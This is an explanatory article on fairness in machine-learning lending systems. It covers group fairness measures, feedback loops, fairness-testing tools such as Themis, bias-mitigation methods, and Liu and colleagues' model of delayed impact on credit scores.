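# Why testing a model for bias is not enough: fairness in machine-learning systems that change their environment

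## From a fair model to a fair system

Algorithmic fairness studies whether software that makes or informs decisions about people treats groups justly. Most of this work concerns machine learning, in which a program derives its rule from past cases instead of following one a programmer wrote. Banks use such rules to choose borrowers, and police forces use them to plan patrols. A learned rule can reproduce discrimination in the past cases, and it can serve a group badly because the data contain few of its members. To check for these problems, engineers run the finished model on a fixed set of recorded cases and compare the results across groups. If the results differ too much, they adjust the data, the training or the outputs and test again.

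*FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025), which presents a tool for simulating a design before anyone builds it, calls this practice model-centric because it evaluates and improves a given model at one point in time. A bank keeps lending after that point, and its decisions alter the finances of people who later apply for another loan. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (Gohar, Tang and colleagues, 2024) surveys research on fairness over longer periods and warns that off-the-shelf methods may not secure it. The claim to be tested is that model tests are not enough to judge the system a model belongs to, which is much weaker than saying they are useless. A model that turns away reliable borrowers from one group is a problem on any view, and a test on fixed data can reveal it before anyone applies for a loan.

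### The lending example

*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) uses a simple lending case that illustrates most of the argument. A bank's model is a learned function that estimates an applicant's chance of repaying from what the bank knows about them, chiefly their credit score. The bank lends to everyone whose estimate is above a threshold it sets. The borrower's credit score rises if they repay and falls if they default. The bank adds the result to its records and occasionally trains a new model on them.

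The effect of a refusal on an applicant's credit score is less clear. Liu et al. note that a denied credit inquiry may lower the score, but only slightly compared with a default, and they leave this effect out of their main analysis. She et al. include it because a refused applicant may try several other lenders, and each lender's inquiry lowers the score a little more.

An ML-enabled system is software containing one or more machine-learning models, together with the rules, interfaces and people that turn the models' predictions into decisions. Here, those are the threshold, the application form and any loan officer who can overrule the model. The environment is everything outside the system that the system senses and affects, such as the applicants, the credit bureaus and the other banks.

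A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, for which unjustified differences in treatment count as discrimination. Whether a difference is justified depends on the decision. Carnegie Mellon University's *Fairness*, a textbook chapter, points out that US law forbids a lender to use a customer's sex in approving a mortgage, while a doctor may have good reason to consider a patient's sex when making a diagnosis.

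A feedback loop forms when a system's decision changes its environment and that change affects the system's later inputs or decisions. A reinforcing loop amplifies the initial change. For example, an applicant who is refused a loan may turn to other lenders, whose credit inquiries lower the applicant's score and make another refusal more likely. A balancing loop reduces the initial change. If the bank underrates a group but still lends to some of its members, their repayments raise their scores and shrink the original error.

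### Two measures, worked through

Write A for the applicant's group, Ŷ = 1 for an approval and Y = 1 for an applicant who would repay. Demographic parity requires the bank to approve both groups at the same rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

Equal opportunity, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced, makes the same demand only for people who would repay:

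P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b, Y = 1)

In practice, engineers require only that the two sides differ by less than some small number. In an invented example, 100 people from each group apply. The bank first uses one threshold for everybody, then tries a lower one for group b.

| Group and threshold | Would repay | Approved | Approved and would repay | Approval rate | Approval rate among those who would repay |
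|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 60 | 50 | 45 | 50% | 45/60 = 75% |
| b, same threshold | 40 | 35 | 30 | 35% | 30/40 = 75% |
| b, lower threshold | 40 | 50 | 36 | 50% | 36/40 = 90% |

With a single threshold, the bank satisfies equal opportunity exactly but misses demographic parity by 15 percentage points. Group b's approval rate is 70 percent of group a's, which would also fail the four-fifths rule of thumb from US employment law. Lowering the threshold for group b until the overall approval rates match satisfies demographic parity but violates equal opportunity, because approval rates among good borrowers then differ by 15 points. To pass both tests without changing its decisions for group a, the bank would have to approve 30 good applicants and 20 bad ones from group b, in effect selecting less carefully than it does in group a.

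Hardt and colleagues raise that possibility as one objection to demographic parity, since a lender can satisfy it by picking qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other. They also object that demographic parity rules out a perfect predictor, which here would approve 60 people from group a and 40 from group b. Equal opportunity is less open to both objections, but applying it requires knowing who would have repaid.

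Both measures are oblivious, in Hardt and colleagues' term, meaning that they depend only on the joint statistics of group, decision and true outcome. If each of these has two possible values, the statistics consist of eight counts. They do not include the features, the inner form of the model or the reasons for a disparity, and Hardt and colleagues prove that no oblivious test can distinguish certain situations that people would judge quite differently. (Another common test changes only the protected attribute of an input and checks whether the output changes.) The eight counts also leave out everything that happens afterwards, so two banks with identical counts today could leave group b with very different credit scores next year.

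### Four routes to an unfair system

Even if a model passes its bias test, the system that uses it can be unfair for four reasons: decisions can change the people being judged; decisions can determine what data the system gets back; people can use, ignore or adopt the model's output unevenly; and other components or competing systems can alter the result.

The first change is in people. Under the lower threshold in the table, 14 borrowers from group b default instead of 5, and each default lowers the score that the bank will use for the borrower's next application. Six more borrowers from the group also repay, which raises their scores. The net effect on the group therefore depends on how much a default lowers a score compared with how much a repayment raises it. Liu and colleagues proved when each fairness rule helps and when it harms. In the table, a loan that harms its borrower counts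 the same as any other approval.

The bank's records also depend on its own lending decisions. It learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, a problem called selective labels. With a single threshold, it refuses 65 members of group b and never learns that ten of them would have repaid. It therefore cannot compute equal opportunity from its own loan book, because the calculation must include the good applicants it refused. It can still compute approval rates, and the Carnegie Mellon University chapter accordingly describes demographic parity as straightforward to monitor in production and wrongful refusals as very hard to count there. If the next model is trained only on approved loans, it will also lack data on the applicants the bank refused.

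The people who act on a model's predictions can also bias the decision. The Carnegie Mellon University chapter describes research by the geographer Nick Lally on predictive policing, in which officers tended to use a prediction as a pretext when it matched their own biases and to ignore it otherwise. A loan officer with wide discretion could do the same with a repayment estimate, and a branch that never adopts the tool gets none of its benefits. The chapter also argues, without measuring the effect, that an audited model may make such bias harder to challenge because the audit makes the whole process seem objective.

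Unfairness that arises through other components and competitors has the clearest mathematical treatment. In *Fairness Under Composition*, Dwork and Ilvento (2018) consider an employer and a household-goods seller competing for an advertising slot. Even if each chooses its audience fairly, equally qualified people will see the job advertisement at different rates if the seller outbids the employer more often for some of them. Dwork and Ilvento prove that for any two such tasks, under mild conditions, there are individually fair classifiers whose combination is unfair, whatever rule decides between them when both select the same person. They also show that a designer can sometimes combine seemingly unfair components into a fair system, so testing one component alone can mislead in either direction.

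*Fairness under Competition* (Gradwohl, Shapira and Tennenholtz, 2025) applies the point to lending. Suppose two banks each approve 75 percent of the creditworthy applicants in each of two groups, a and b, so both banks satisfy equal opportunity. For group a, each bank has trained a model on its own data, and the two models err independently, so both banks refuse a creditworthy applicant with probability 0.25 × 0.25, or about 6 percent. Neither bank has enough data on group b, so both buy the same model from a third party. Anyone in group b whom one bank refuses is then refused by the other too, and 25 percent of the group's creditworthy applicants get no loan.

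The gap, almost 19 percentage points, follows from a general formula. If a bank wrongly refuses a share β of good applicants, let σ = √(β(1 − β)), and let ρ be the correlation between the two banks' approvals of good applicants within a group. The difference between the groups in the chance of at least one offer is then

σ₁σ₂ |ρₐ − ρ_b|

Here σ₁σ₂ is 0.1875 and the correlations are 0 and 1. The size of the gap depends on what applicants want. The full gap remains if one offer is enough, but it disappears if two offers are worth exactly twice as much as one. The gap also shrinks as the models become more accurate, because with two equally accurate banks it cannot exceed β (as long as β is at most one half). Improving the models' accuracy therefore limits this system-level harm, although passing the fairness test does not remove it.

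Gradwohl and colleagues then looked for the effect in about 890,000 loans from the lending platform Lending Club. They trained pairs of simple classifiers, adjusted each one to satisfy equal opportunity, and measured the gap across the market before and after. In three set-ups where both lenders faced the same applicants, the adjustment widened the market gap in roughly three quarters or more of runs with 300 training examples, and in 30, 16 and 17 percent of runs with 100,000. In a fourth set-up, where one lender served only part of the population, the effect had disappeared at 100,000 examples. The increase can be tiny. In the one run they report in full, the gap grew from 0.02 to 0.44 percentage points. The public data contain no demographic information, so they used having a mortgage as a substitute for the protected attribute. The experiments make it plausible that repairing each model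 separately can backfire, but they don't establish how much anyone loses when it does.

### Where a decision comes back in

"Feedback" covers several mechanisms, and a remedy for one may have no effect on another. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) groups them by which part of the decision process the decision affects. It traces the process from the population to the applicant pool, through an applicant's recorded features and outcome, to the model and the decision, and identifies five points where the decision can feed back.

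| Loop | What the decision alters | In lending | Bias it can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who enters the pool | A group that expects refusal stops applying | Representation |
| Individual | The person's actual characteristics | A loan changes a borrower's real ability to repay | Historical |
| Feature | The recorded characteristics | Repayment or default moves the credit score | Measurement |
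| ML model | The data for training the next model | Only approved loans add a result to the records | Representation |
| Outcome | The result that the model tries to predict | A higher interest rate makes default likelier | Measurement |

Representation bias means that the data no longer match the population. Measurement bias means that a recorded feature or outcome reflects the real thing less accurately in some groups than in others. Historical bias means that the data, which may be accurate, describe inequality caused by earlier unfair treatment. The difference between the individual and feature loops matters most for a bank deciding what to fix. Better measurement would help if a borrower's score has fallen while their ability to repay has not. It would only record the damage more accurately if the loan has left the borrower poorer.

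Pagan and colleagues checked the scheme against 24 papers and could classify every example, though they acknowledge that it could be divided more finely. In lending, all five loops can run at once. However, the scheme's diagram follows a single decision process, and unfairness can also arise without a loop. A loan officer who selectively overrules the model, or two rival banks that buy the same model, can produce an unfair result on the first day.

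Writers also disagree about what a reinforcing loop is. One group describes it as a loop that pushes the environment towards a risky outcome. Pagan and colleagues separate amplification from harm. Their definition seems more useful, since a loop that steadily raises the scores of people who repay is both reinforcing and welcome. They prefer to ask whether a system settles into a stable state, and whether that state is desirable.

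Pagan and colleagues simulated a content recommender with 1,000 users in two groups, and the results show why it is hard to guess whether a feedback loop will increase or reduce bias. In one simulation, users who did not receive a recommendation left, and newcomers tended to come from whichever group was already larger. After 10,000 steps, the second group had shrunk from 504 users to 89. In another, the recommender initially underestimated the second group's interest, but the feature loop corrected the error as new clicks came in, and the bias had almost disappeared by 50,000 steps. The researchers chose the starting conditions to illustrate each loop, so the simulations don't show how often loops in real systems increase or reduce bias.

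## How fairness tests and bias repairs work on fixed data

Feedback loops take time to run, and most fairness tests finish before a system has made a single real decision. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Testing*, surveyed 100 papers on such tests. They define fairness testing as running software on chosen inputs to reveal departures from a required fairness condition, and they call the defect behind a departure a fairness bug. The usual procedure has four steps:

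1. Engineers state a fairness condition, for example that changing an applicant's group must never change the decision.
2. They gather inputs, either recorded cases or artificial ones that a program generates.
3. They run the software and judge its outputs with a test oracle, which is a rule for telling acceptable outputs from faulty ones.
4. They report the violations, repair the software and test again.

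The first step largely determines what the other steps can detect. The single threshold in the lending table passes a test of equal opportunity but fails a test of demographic parity on the same 200 applicants. IBM's AI Fairness 360 toolkit offers more than 70 fairness measures, and many of them cannot be satisfied at the same time. Engineers therefore have to choose among them, and Chen and colleagues think everyone with a stake in the decisions should negotiate that choice.

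### Themis: random applications, flipped attributes

*Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) introduced Themis, the usual starting point for later test generators. Themis needs the program, a description of the values each input field can take, a confidence level and a margin of error, but no training data or record of who repaid.

In the lending case, Themis fills in an application at random and runs the program on it. It then reruns the program with each alternative value of the protected attribute, keeping the rest of the application the same. If any run gives a different decision, Themis counts the application as a violation and moves on to a new one. The share of applications that are violations is the causal discrimination score. A program with a score of zero satisfies causal fairness, also known as passing the attribute-flip test.

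Themis stops sampling when its estimate is precise enough:

z√(p(1 − p)/r) < ε

Here p is the share of violations so far, r is the number of applications tried, ε is the margin of error, and z depends on the confidence level. With 99 percent confidence and a margin of five percentage points, the worst case (p = 0.5) takes 664 applications, however many possible applications there are. The formula is unreliable when Themis has found no violations, because the margin is then zero for any number of tries. Themis reduces this problem by setting a minimum sample size. A more cautious standard rule of thumb is that after r random applications without a violation, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/r at 95 percent confidence, or 0.3 percent for 1,000 applications.

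Themis also computes a group discrimination score, the difference between the highest and lowest approval rates across groups. This measures demographic parity on random applications. Galhotra and colleagues use a hypothetical lender to show why this score is not enough. The lender approves a random 30 percent of one group and the 30 percent of the other group with the most savings, so the group score is zero even though the lender treats the groups differently. They also prove that the group score never exceeds the causal score.

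They tried Themis on 20 trained programs, built from eight learning systems and two public datasets. One dataset contains US census records, used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and the other contains German credit records. Other researchers had designed 12 of the 20 programs specifically to avoid discrimination. Two of those 12, both trained on the census data, gave these results:

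| Program | Attribute tested | Group score | Causal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree designed to be fair on gender | Gender | 0.52% | 11.27% |
| Same decision tree | Race | 36.55% | 38.40% |
| Naive Bayes classifier designed to be fair on race | Race | 0.08% | 0.08% |
| Same naive Bayes classifier | Gender | 35.20% | 34.50% |

On average, the decision tree treated men and women almost identically. But its decision changed for about one application in nine when only gender changed, so the differences favoring men and those favoring women must have nearly cancelled out. Both programs did far worse on the attribute that their designers had not built them to protect. The eight programs not designed for fairness typically discriminated less than the others, with logistic regression as the exception.

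In the last row, the group score exceeds the causal score, which the proof rules out, so sampling error presumably accounts for at least 0.7 points. More importantly, Galhotra and colleagues describe the 11 percent as a share of individuals, but Themis drew its applications uniformly from all permitted combinations of values, including many that few real people have. Themis can instead use a sample that represents a bank's actual customers, but the researchers did not evaluate it that way.

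Testing every combination of attributes would take a lot of computation, since the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of attributes. A program that discriminates by gender also discriminates by gender and race taken together, so once Themis finds the first, it can skip testing the larger set. In a search for all sets of attributes with a score of at least 75 percent, this cut the number of causal tests by a factor of 148 on average. A few extreme cases inflate that average, and the geometric mean is 26.

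### Searching for violations

Random sampling wastes effort when violations are rare. Aequitas, a tool by Udeshi and colleagues, works in two phases: it samples at random until it finds some violations, then makes small changes to the other fields of those applications to look for more. The second phase relies on the assumption that a model treats similar inputs similarly, so that violations cluster. Other researchers kept the two phases and improved the search. SG, by Aggarwal and colleagues, approximates the model with a decision tree and generates applications that follow each of the tree's branches.

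Gradient-guided tools use the model's internals to compute a gradient, which shows how much the output would change with a small change in each input. Suppose a bank approves applicants whose estimated chance of repaying is at least 0.50, and switching an applicant's group lowers the estimate by 0.03. An applicant at 0.70 gets a loan either way, but one at 0.51 is rejected after the switch. ADF, a tool by Zhang and colleagues for neural networks, therefore starts from an ordinary applicant and uses the gradient to change the features that move the estimate towards the threshold fastest. Once it finds a violation, it uses gradients again to search for more among similar applicants. A successor, EIDIG, computes fewer gradients and is less likely to get stuck while searching.

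The gain in speed can be considerable. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), a survey of the wider field, mentions one later generator that produced 3.72 times as many successful test cases as Themis across 12 benchmarks. That figure measures how well the search works. Many violations close to the threshold prove that the model uses the protected attribute, but they don't show how many real applicants are that close. *Fairway* (2020), which presents a repair method, describes Themis, Aequitas and similar tools as generators of test cases for finding bias in a trained model, and that seems a fair description of their scope.

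A generated applicant may also be impossible, as in Chen and colleagues' example of a loan to a ten-year-old. Flipping one attribute while holding everything else constant causes a related problem when other features depend on that attribute. The relative size of a patient's organs in a medical scan can depend on age, for example, so changing only the recorded age produces a patient who could not exist. Counterfactual fairness, a more demanding condition, requires the tester to change the dependent features too. This is more realistic, but the tester must first know which features depend on which. Most of the generators in the survey use the simpler flip.

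### Judging pairs and judging rates

There are two main kinds of test oracle for fairness. One, the pairwise oracle, compares the outputs for two inputs that should receive the same treatment. The tester does not need to know the right decision, only that the two decisions should agree, which is why Themis can work without repayment records. Outside lending, Díaz and colleagues replaced "old" with "young" in sentences and checked whether software for detecting emotion in text scored the two versions differently. If the output is a number, such as an interest rate, the tester also has to decide how large a difference is acceptable.

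A statistical oracle compares rates across groups, as demographic parity and equal opportunity do. It can use real applicants, so it avoids testing with applicants who could not exist, but it cannot identify which individuals the software treated unfairly. Someone must also decide how large a gap between groups counts as a violation. Requiring a gap of exactly zero would be too strict, and Chen and colleagues found no generally accepted way to choose a larger number.

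Some researchers use a permutation test instead. It shuffles the group labels many times and counts how often chance produces a gap at least as large as the observed one. In the lending table, the bank approves 50 of 100 applicants from group a and 35 of 100 from group b. Shuffling would produce a gap of 15 points or more a little under 5 percent of the time, so the gap is barely statistically significant by the usual 5 percent threshold. With half as many applicants and the same approval rates, it would not be significant. A permutation test helps separate a real difference from noise, but it cannot show how large a difference is tolerable.

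The two kinds of oracle can give conflicting results for the same software. The decision tree in the Themis experiment has a tiny gap in rates but many pairwise violations. A threshold that ignores group has no pairwise violations but may have a large gap in rates. This conflict causes problems when engineers repair a model, because most repairs are designed to reduce the gap in rates.

### Repairs before, during and after training

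*Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) collects 341 publications on such repairs, known as bias mitigation, and sorts them by whether the repair comes before, during or after training.

Deleting the protected attribute does not necessarily make software fairer. When Chakraborty and colleagues tried it, the resulting software was about as unfair as before, because other features carried much of the same information. In 2016, Amazon's software for choosing where to offer same-day delivery did not use race, but it used postal codes and left out many Black neighborhoods.

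Reweighting acts before training. It leaves every record as it is but gives some records more influence on the model. The weight of a record depends on the person's group a and outcome y:

w(a, y) = P(A = a) P(Y = y) / P(A = a, Y = y)

In the lending table, 60 of 100 people in group a and 40 of 100 in group b would repay. If the bank had complete records on all of them, a repaying member of group a would get a weight of 0.25/0.30, or 0.83, and a defaulting member would get 0.25/0.20, or 1.25. In group b, repaying members would get 1.25 and defaulting members 0.83. After weighting, each group counts as 50 repayments and 50 defaults, so group membership no longer predicts repayment in the data. The drawback is that the weighted data conceal a real difference in repayment rates between the groups in this example.

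A method called the prejudice remover acts during training. Ordinary training looks for the model with the smallest prediction error. The prejudice remover adds a penalty for unfairness, so that training minimizes

error + η × unfairness

where η sets the strength of the penalty. In a simplified example, model 1 has an error of 0.20 and a gap in approval rates of 0.15, while model 2 has an error of 0.23 and a gap of 0.05. With η = 0.1 the totals are 0.215 and 0.235, and training selects model 1. With η = 0.5 they are 0.275 and 0.255, and it selects model 2. The choice switches at η = 0.3, where the bank is in effect accepting three points of extra error to remove ten points of disparity. The data can't tell the bank whether that is a good exchange.

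Reject option classification is applied after training and changes only uncertain decisions. The bank might treat estimates between 0.40 and 0.60 as uncertain. Within that range, it would approve everyone from the disadvantaged group and refuse everyone from the other group. An applicant from group b with an estimate of 0.45 would now get a loan, and an applicant from group a with an estimate of 0.55 no longer would. The bank can use this method on a model that it bought and cannot retrain.

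It also guarantees that the system will fail an attribute-flip test, since changing the group of anyone in the uncertain range changes the decision. The lower threshold for group b in the lending table fails the test for the same reason. A bank that wants equal approval rates and decisions that never depend on group may find that no repair of this type achieves both.

### How well the repairs work

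*A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compares 17 methods of repairing bias, applied to seven types of model on eight prediction tasks from five public datasets. The researchers repeated each application 50 times, each time training on a random 70 percent of the data and testing on the rest. They compared the results with those of unrepaired models, using 11 measures of predictive performance, such as accuracy, and four of fairness.

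The repairs significantly reduced performance in 53 percent of the scenarios and significantly improved fairness in 46 percent. In 25 percent, both fairness and performance got worse. No method was best in every scenario, and the most successful one beat the others in 30 percent.

How often repairs work depends on the fairness measure. Repairs significantly narrowed the gap in approval rates in 59 percent of applications, the gap in approval rates among people with good outcomes (equal opportunity) in 52 percent, and the gap in overall error rates in only 24 percent. Repairs that narrowed the first two gaps tended to widen the gap in error rates, though the correlation was weak. A team that tracks only approval rates could therefore make its model less accurate for one group than for another without noticing.

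To judge whether a loss of performance was worth it, Chen and colleagues compared each repair with a crude alternative that overwrites a random share of the model's answers with the most common answer in the data. Overwriting all of them gives everybody the same decision, which eliminates any gap in approval rates but makes the model useless. A serious repair should achieve a better balance between fairness and performance. Reweighting either did so or improved both in 77 percent of cases, compared with only 13 percent for one variant of another method. A technique that disguises group information in the data improved fairness most often, in 71 percent of scenarios, but it caused a large loss of performance in 89 percent.

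The 46 percent is an average that gives weak methods the same weight as good ones and includes measures that a method was never meant to improve, so it does not show that repairs usually fail. An engineer who has settled on one measure and tries several methods can probably do better. The results show that engineers cannot assume a repair has worked just because they applied it, and that they need to check measures other than the target.

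The survey of fairness testing describes experiments by Qian and colleagues in which most of the bias repairs tested had drawbacks, such as lower accuracy or more variable results between training runs. Hort and Sarro found that a repair can also weaken distinctions the designer wants to keep, such as higher grades for students who complete their homework.

Chen and colleagues tested every repair on held-out records from the same dataset used for training. One of the five datasets comes from the 1994 US census. An improvement on such data shows that the repaired model would have produced a smaller gap among those people, whose circumstances the model cannot affect.

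### What researchers have tested

Chen and colleagues collected the 100 papers in their survey between March and May 2023. Of these, 49 used income prediction, 33 used credit risk, 26 used the prediction of crime or reoffending, and only one used hiring; some papers used several tasks. Income prediction is convenient because the census data are public and well known, but it is an odd basis for research on fair decisions. The software guesses whether someone earned more than $50,000, and no decision follows that could benefit or harm the person or change their later income.

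The survey also sorts the papers by which part of the software they test: the training data, the training program, the software library that program uses, the finished model, or the components that involve no machine learning, such as data storage and user interfaces. Most techniques test the model. Others test the data or the training program, and some of these catch problems that arise outside the model itself. For instance, Hooker and colleagues showed that compressing an image classifier to run on cheaper hardware can amplify gender bias. Chen and colleagues found no work that tested the libraries or the components without machine learning for fairness. They also found that the research concentrated on testing before deployment rather than on runtime monitoring.

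The finding of "none" may no longer hold, since the search is more than three years old. The more recent reviews classify papers differently, so their counts are not directly comparable, but the field's emphasis seems to have changed little. Nepomuceno and Petrillo (2025), in *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness*, selected 95 studies from a search they updated in September 2025. They found that research was growing but still focused heavily on methods and algorithms, especially group fairness and corrections after training. Work on the early stages of development was scarcer, and few studies involved companies.

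Valença and de Souza Santos (2026), in *Fairness Across Fields*, reviewed 45 literature reviews from software engineering, published between 2017 and 2025. All 45 define fairness in terms of how a system distributes results. Techniques that modify the model or algorithm appear in 39, while four discuss building fairness into the design process, three discuss audits and two discuss how to elicit fairness requirements. The challenge the reviews mention most often is that fairness depends on context, but an engineer can apply most of the remedies they list without knowing much about the context.

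In their position paper *How Fair is Software Fairness Testing?*, Barcomb, Licorish and colleagues (2026) argue that much fairness testing still examines isolated models and neglects the larger systems around them. The paper offers informed opinion rather than a new count. They also object that benchmark datasets leave out many dialects and regions, and that tests often treat the majority group's results as the standard for everyone else.

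In 2022, *Software Fairness*, by Soremekun, Papadakis and colleagues, examined 164 publications and already found little work on sequences of decisions or on fairness problems that emerge over time. Work on models continues with papers such as *FairRF* (2026), on searching for fairness across single and combined protected attributes, and *Fairness Invariants* (2026), on explaining and mitigating fairness bugs.

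### A threshold that passes every flip test

Suppose the bank approves everyone with a credit score of at least 620 and considers nothing else. Changing an applicant's group never changes the decision, so the causal discrimination score is zero. No sampling is necessary because this follows from the rule itself. The guarantee covers every possible applicant and will still hold next year if the bank keeps the rule.

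The guarantee is compatible with very different approval rates, because scores may differ between groups. Galhotra and colleagues give a similar example, in which a program ignores age but considers income and savings, and therefore approves more of the older applicants. Suppose that the 620 rule produces the decisions in the lending table. In group a, 45 borrowers repay and 5 default, and in group b, 30 repay and 5 default. Two invented sets of credit-bureau rules, under which refused applicants keep their scores, would change the average score of each group of 100 applicants as follows:

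| Effect on a borrower's score | Average change, group a | Average change, group b |
|---|---|---|
| Repayment adds 50 points, default removes 100 | +17.5 | +10.0 |
| Repayment adds 20 points, default removes 150 | +1.5 | −1.5 |

In the first case, both groups gain, though group a gains more. In the second, group b's average score falls. The flip test gives the same result in both cases, because repayments and defaults happen after the program has finished and the credit bureaus' response is not one of its inputs. Equal opportunity and demographic parity don't distinguish the two cases either.

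A pass therefore means different things for different types of test. If a model passes a statistical test, the gap between groups was within the chosen limit for the people in the dataset, allowing for sampling error, and should also be within it for new applicants who resemble them. A random flip test puts an upper limit on the share of possible applications for which changing the applicant's group would change the decision. A directed search that finds no violation shows only that it found none in the time available. Chen and colleagues knew of no research on how to tell when a set of fairness tests is large enough.

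All of these tests assume fixed inputs, and the statistical ones also assume a fixed population. A test can make these assumptions and still cover more than the model. Themis accepts any program that turns inputs into a decision, so the bank could run it on the model together with the threshold and any other automated rules, and find discrimination that a test of the model alone would miss. But Themis treats each run as independent, so a refusal in one run can't lower the score in another or lead anyone to stop applying.

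In the second case above, some borrowers from group b who cleared 620 this year may not clear it next year, and the gap in approval rates could widen even if nobody changes the software. Repeating the test on next year's applicants would reveal the wider gap once it had appeared. To predict the gap in advance, the bank would also need an environment model, an explicit description of how scores respond to loans, repayments and defaults.

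## What mathematical models prove about fair rules over time

Liu and colleagues built a small environment model of lending from three inputs: how many people in each group have each credit score, how likely a person with a given score is to repay, and how far a repayment or a default moves the score. They used it to prove when a fairness rule raises a group's average score and when it lowers it. The proof covers every population that fits its assumptions, so most of the disagreement is about whether real populations fit them.

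### Who gains from a loan

Let π(x) be the share of a group with credit score x, and let p(x) be the probability that someone with that score repays. The bank's policy τ(x) is the share of people with score x who get a loan. Under a threshold policy, τ is 1 above the threshold and 0 below it. Liu and colleagues prove that for any given number of loans, a threshold policy is best for both the bank and the group if the bank's profit and the borrower's expected gain both rise with the score.

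If a repayment adds c₊ points and a default removes c₋, a loan changes the borrower's score by an average of

Δ(x) = c₊ p(x) − c₋ (1 − p(x))

The average score of the whole group then changes by

Δμ = Σ π(x) τ(x) Δ(x)

where the sum runs over all scores. A positive Δμ is an improvement, zero is stagnation, and a negative value is a decline, which Liu and colleagues call active harm. Refused applicants add nothing to the sum because the model assumes that their scores stay the same on average.

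In the experiments, a repayment adds 75 points to a borrower's score and a default removes 150. If the borrower repays with probability p, the expected change in score is Δ = 75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150. In one version, the bank gains 1 unit on each repaid loan and loses 4 on each default, so its expected profit per loan is p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4.

| Chance of repaying | Average change in the borrower's score | Bank's average profit |
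|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −15 | −1.00 |
| 2/3 | 0 | −0.67 |
| 0.75 | +18.75 | −0.25 |
| 0.80 | +30 | 0 |
| 0.90 | +52.5 | +0.50 |

A loan raises a borrower's credit score on average if p, the probability of repayment, exceeds 2/3, but the bank profits on average only if p exceeds 0.8. A bank that cares only about profit therefore rejects people with p between 2/3 and 0.8, and a fairness rule that makes it lend to them raises their scores on average. If the rule also makes the bank lend to people with p below 2/3, those loans lower scores on average. Demographic parity doesn't take p into account, so it doesn't prevent the bank from lending below 2/3.

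### Why the size of a group matters

An invented example shows how much a parity rule can change the bank's lending. Suppose that 20 percent of group b repay with probability 0.9, 20 percent with 0.75, 20 percent with 0.6 and the other 40 percent with 0.4. The bank lends first to the people most likely to repay.

| Share of group b with loans | Average change in group b's score | Bank's profit per 100 members of group b |
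|---|---|---|
| 20% | +10.5 | +10 |
| 40% | +14.25 | +5 |
| 60% | +11.25 | −15 |
| 80% | −0.75 | −55 |

Liu and colleagues plot the average change against the lending rate and call the graph the outcome curve. The curve rises as long as new borrowers have p above 2/3, then falls, and eventually drops below zero. Even at 40 percent, the rate that gives the highest average change, 7 people in every 100 default and lose 150 points each.

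Without a fairness rule, the bank lends to 20 percent of group b. Now suppose that 80 percent of group a repay with probability 0.9 and the rest with probability 0.6, so the bank lends to 80 percent of group a. Demographic parity forces it to choose one rate for both groups, and it picks the rate with the highest total profit. Raising the rate from 20 percent towards 80 earns the bank 0.5 on each additional borrower from group a. On each additional borrower from group b it loses 0.25 at first, then 1, then 2. The best rate therefore depends on how many applicants belong to each group:

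| Group b's share of all applicants | Rate the bank chooses | Average change in group b's score |
|---|---|---|
| Under 20% | 80% | −0.75 |
| 20% to 33% | 60% | +11.25 |
| 33% to 67% | 40% | +14.25 |
| Over 67% | 20% | +10.5 |

The rule, the borrowers and the credit bureau are the same in every row. If group b is a small minority, over-lending to it costs the bank little, so the bank keeps the lending rate that suits group a, and group b's average score falls. If the groups are similar in size, the rule happens to produce the best possible result for group b. Equal opportunity would lend slightly less to a very small group b, lending to about 78 percent of the group. The group's average score would still rise by 0.3 points, but it would rise by 10.5 without any rule. Liu and colleagues call such a shortfall relative harm.

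Their general results have the same structure. Each depends on a particular assumption about the bank or the groups:

| Result | Assumption that carries it |
|---|---|
| A bank that only maximizes profit never lowers a group's average score | Every loan that is profitable for the bank raises the borrower's expected score |
| Demographic parity lowers the disadvantaged group's average score | Lending to the group at the other group's usual rate would lower it, and the group is a small enough share of the population |
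| A fairness rule raises the group's average score more than profit-seeking does | The bank would otherwise lend to the group too little, and the group's share of the population lies in a suitable range |
| Equal opportunity avoids a decline that demographic parity causes | Both groups' scores have the same distribution except that one is shifted down, repayment rises in a straight line with the score, and lending to everyone above the lower group's average would not reduce its scores |
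| Equal opportunity gives the disadvantaged group fewer loans than no rule at all | The bank approves a smaller share of the group, but a larger share of its good applicants |

The assumption in the top row holds in the example because 0.8 is above 2/3. It would fail for a lender that gained as much on a repaid loan as it lost on a default. That lender would break even at 0.5, so it would lend to people with p of 0.6 and lower their scores even without a fairness rule. The situation in the bottom row arises when a group is very unequal, with its good applicants concentrated near the top. Liu and colleagues also found settings in which demographic parity harms a group and equal opportunity helps it, and others in which the reverse is true, so neither rule is safer in general.

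### Real scores, assumed consequences

Liu and colleagues then applied the model to a sample of 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, with separate score distributions and repayment rates for Black and white borrowers. When a default cost the bank 4 times what a repayment earned, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers, but equal opportunity and profit-seeking alone did not. When a default cost 10 times as much, none of the policies lowered it. A loan then breaks even only if the probability of repayment, p, is 10/11, or about 0.91, so the bank lends less to everyone, and equalizing lending rates no longer lowers the score cutoff for Black borrowers as far.

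The distributions are real, but the researchers chose the 75-point and 150-point figures and the bank's gains and losses. The decline was calculated from these numbers, not observed in borrowers. The model covers only one round of lending. Liu and colleagues defend this by arguing that designers usually know when they will next review a system, and that over longer periods changes in the economy may matter more than lending decisions. They find that the results would still hold with a penalty for refusal, as long as profit-seeking alone still doesn't lower the group's average and the benefit of a loan over a refusal still rises with a borrower's score.

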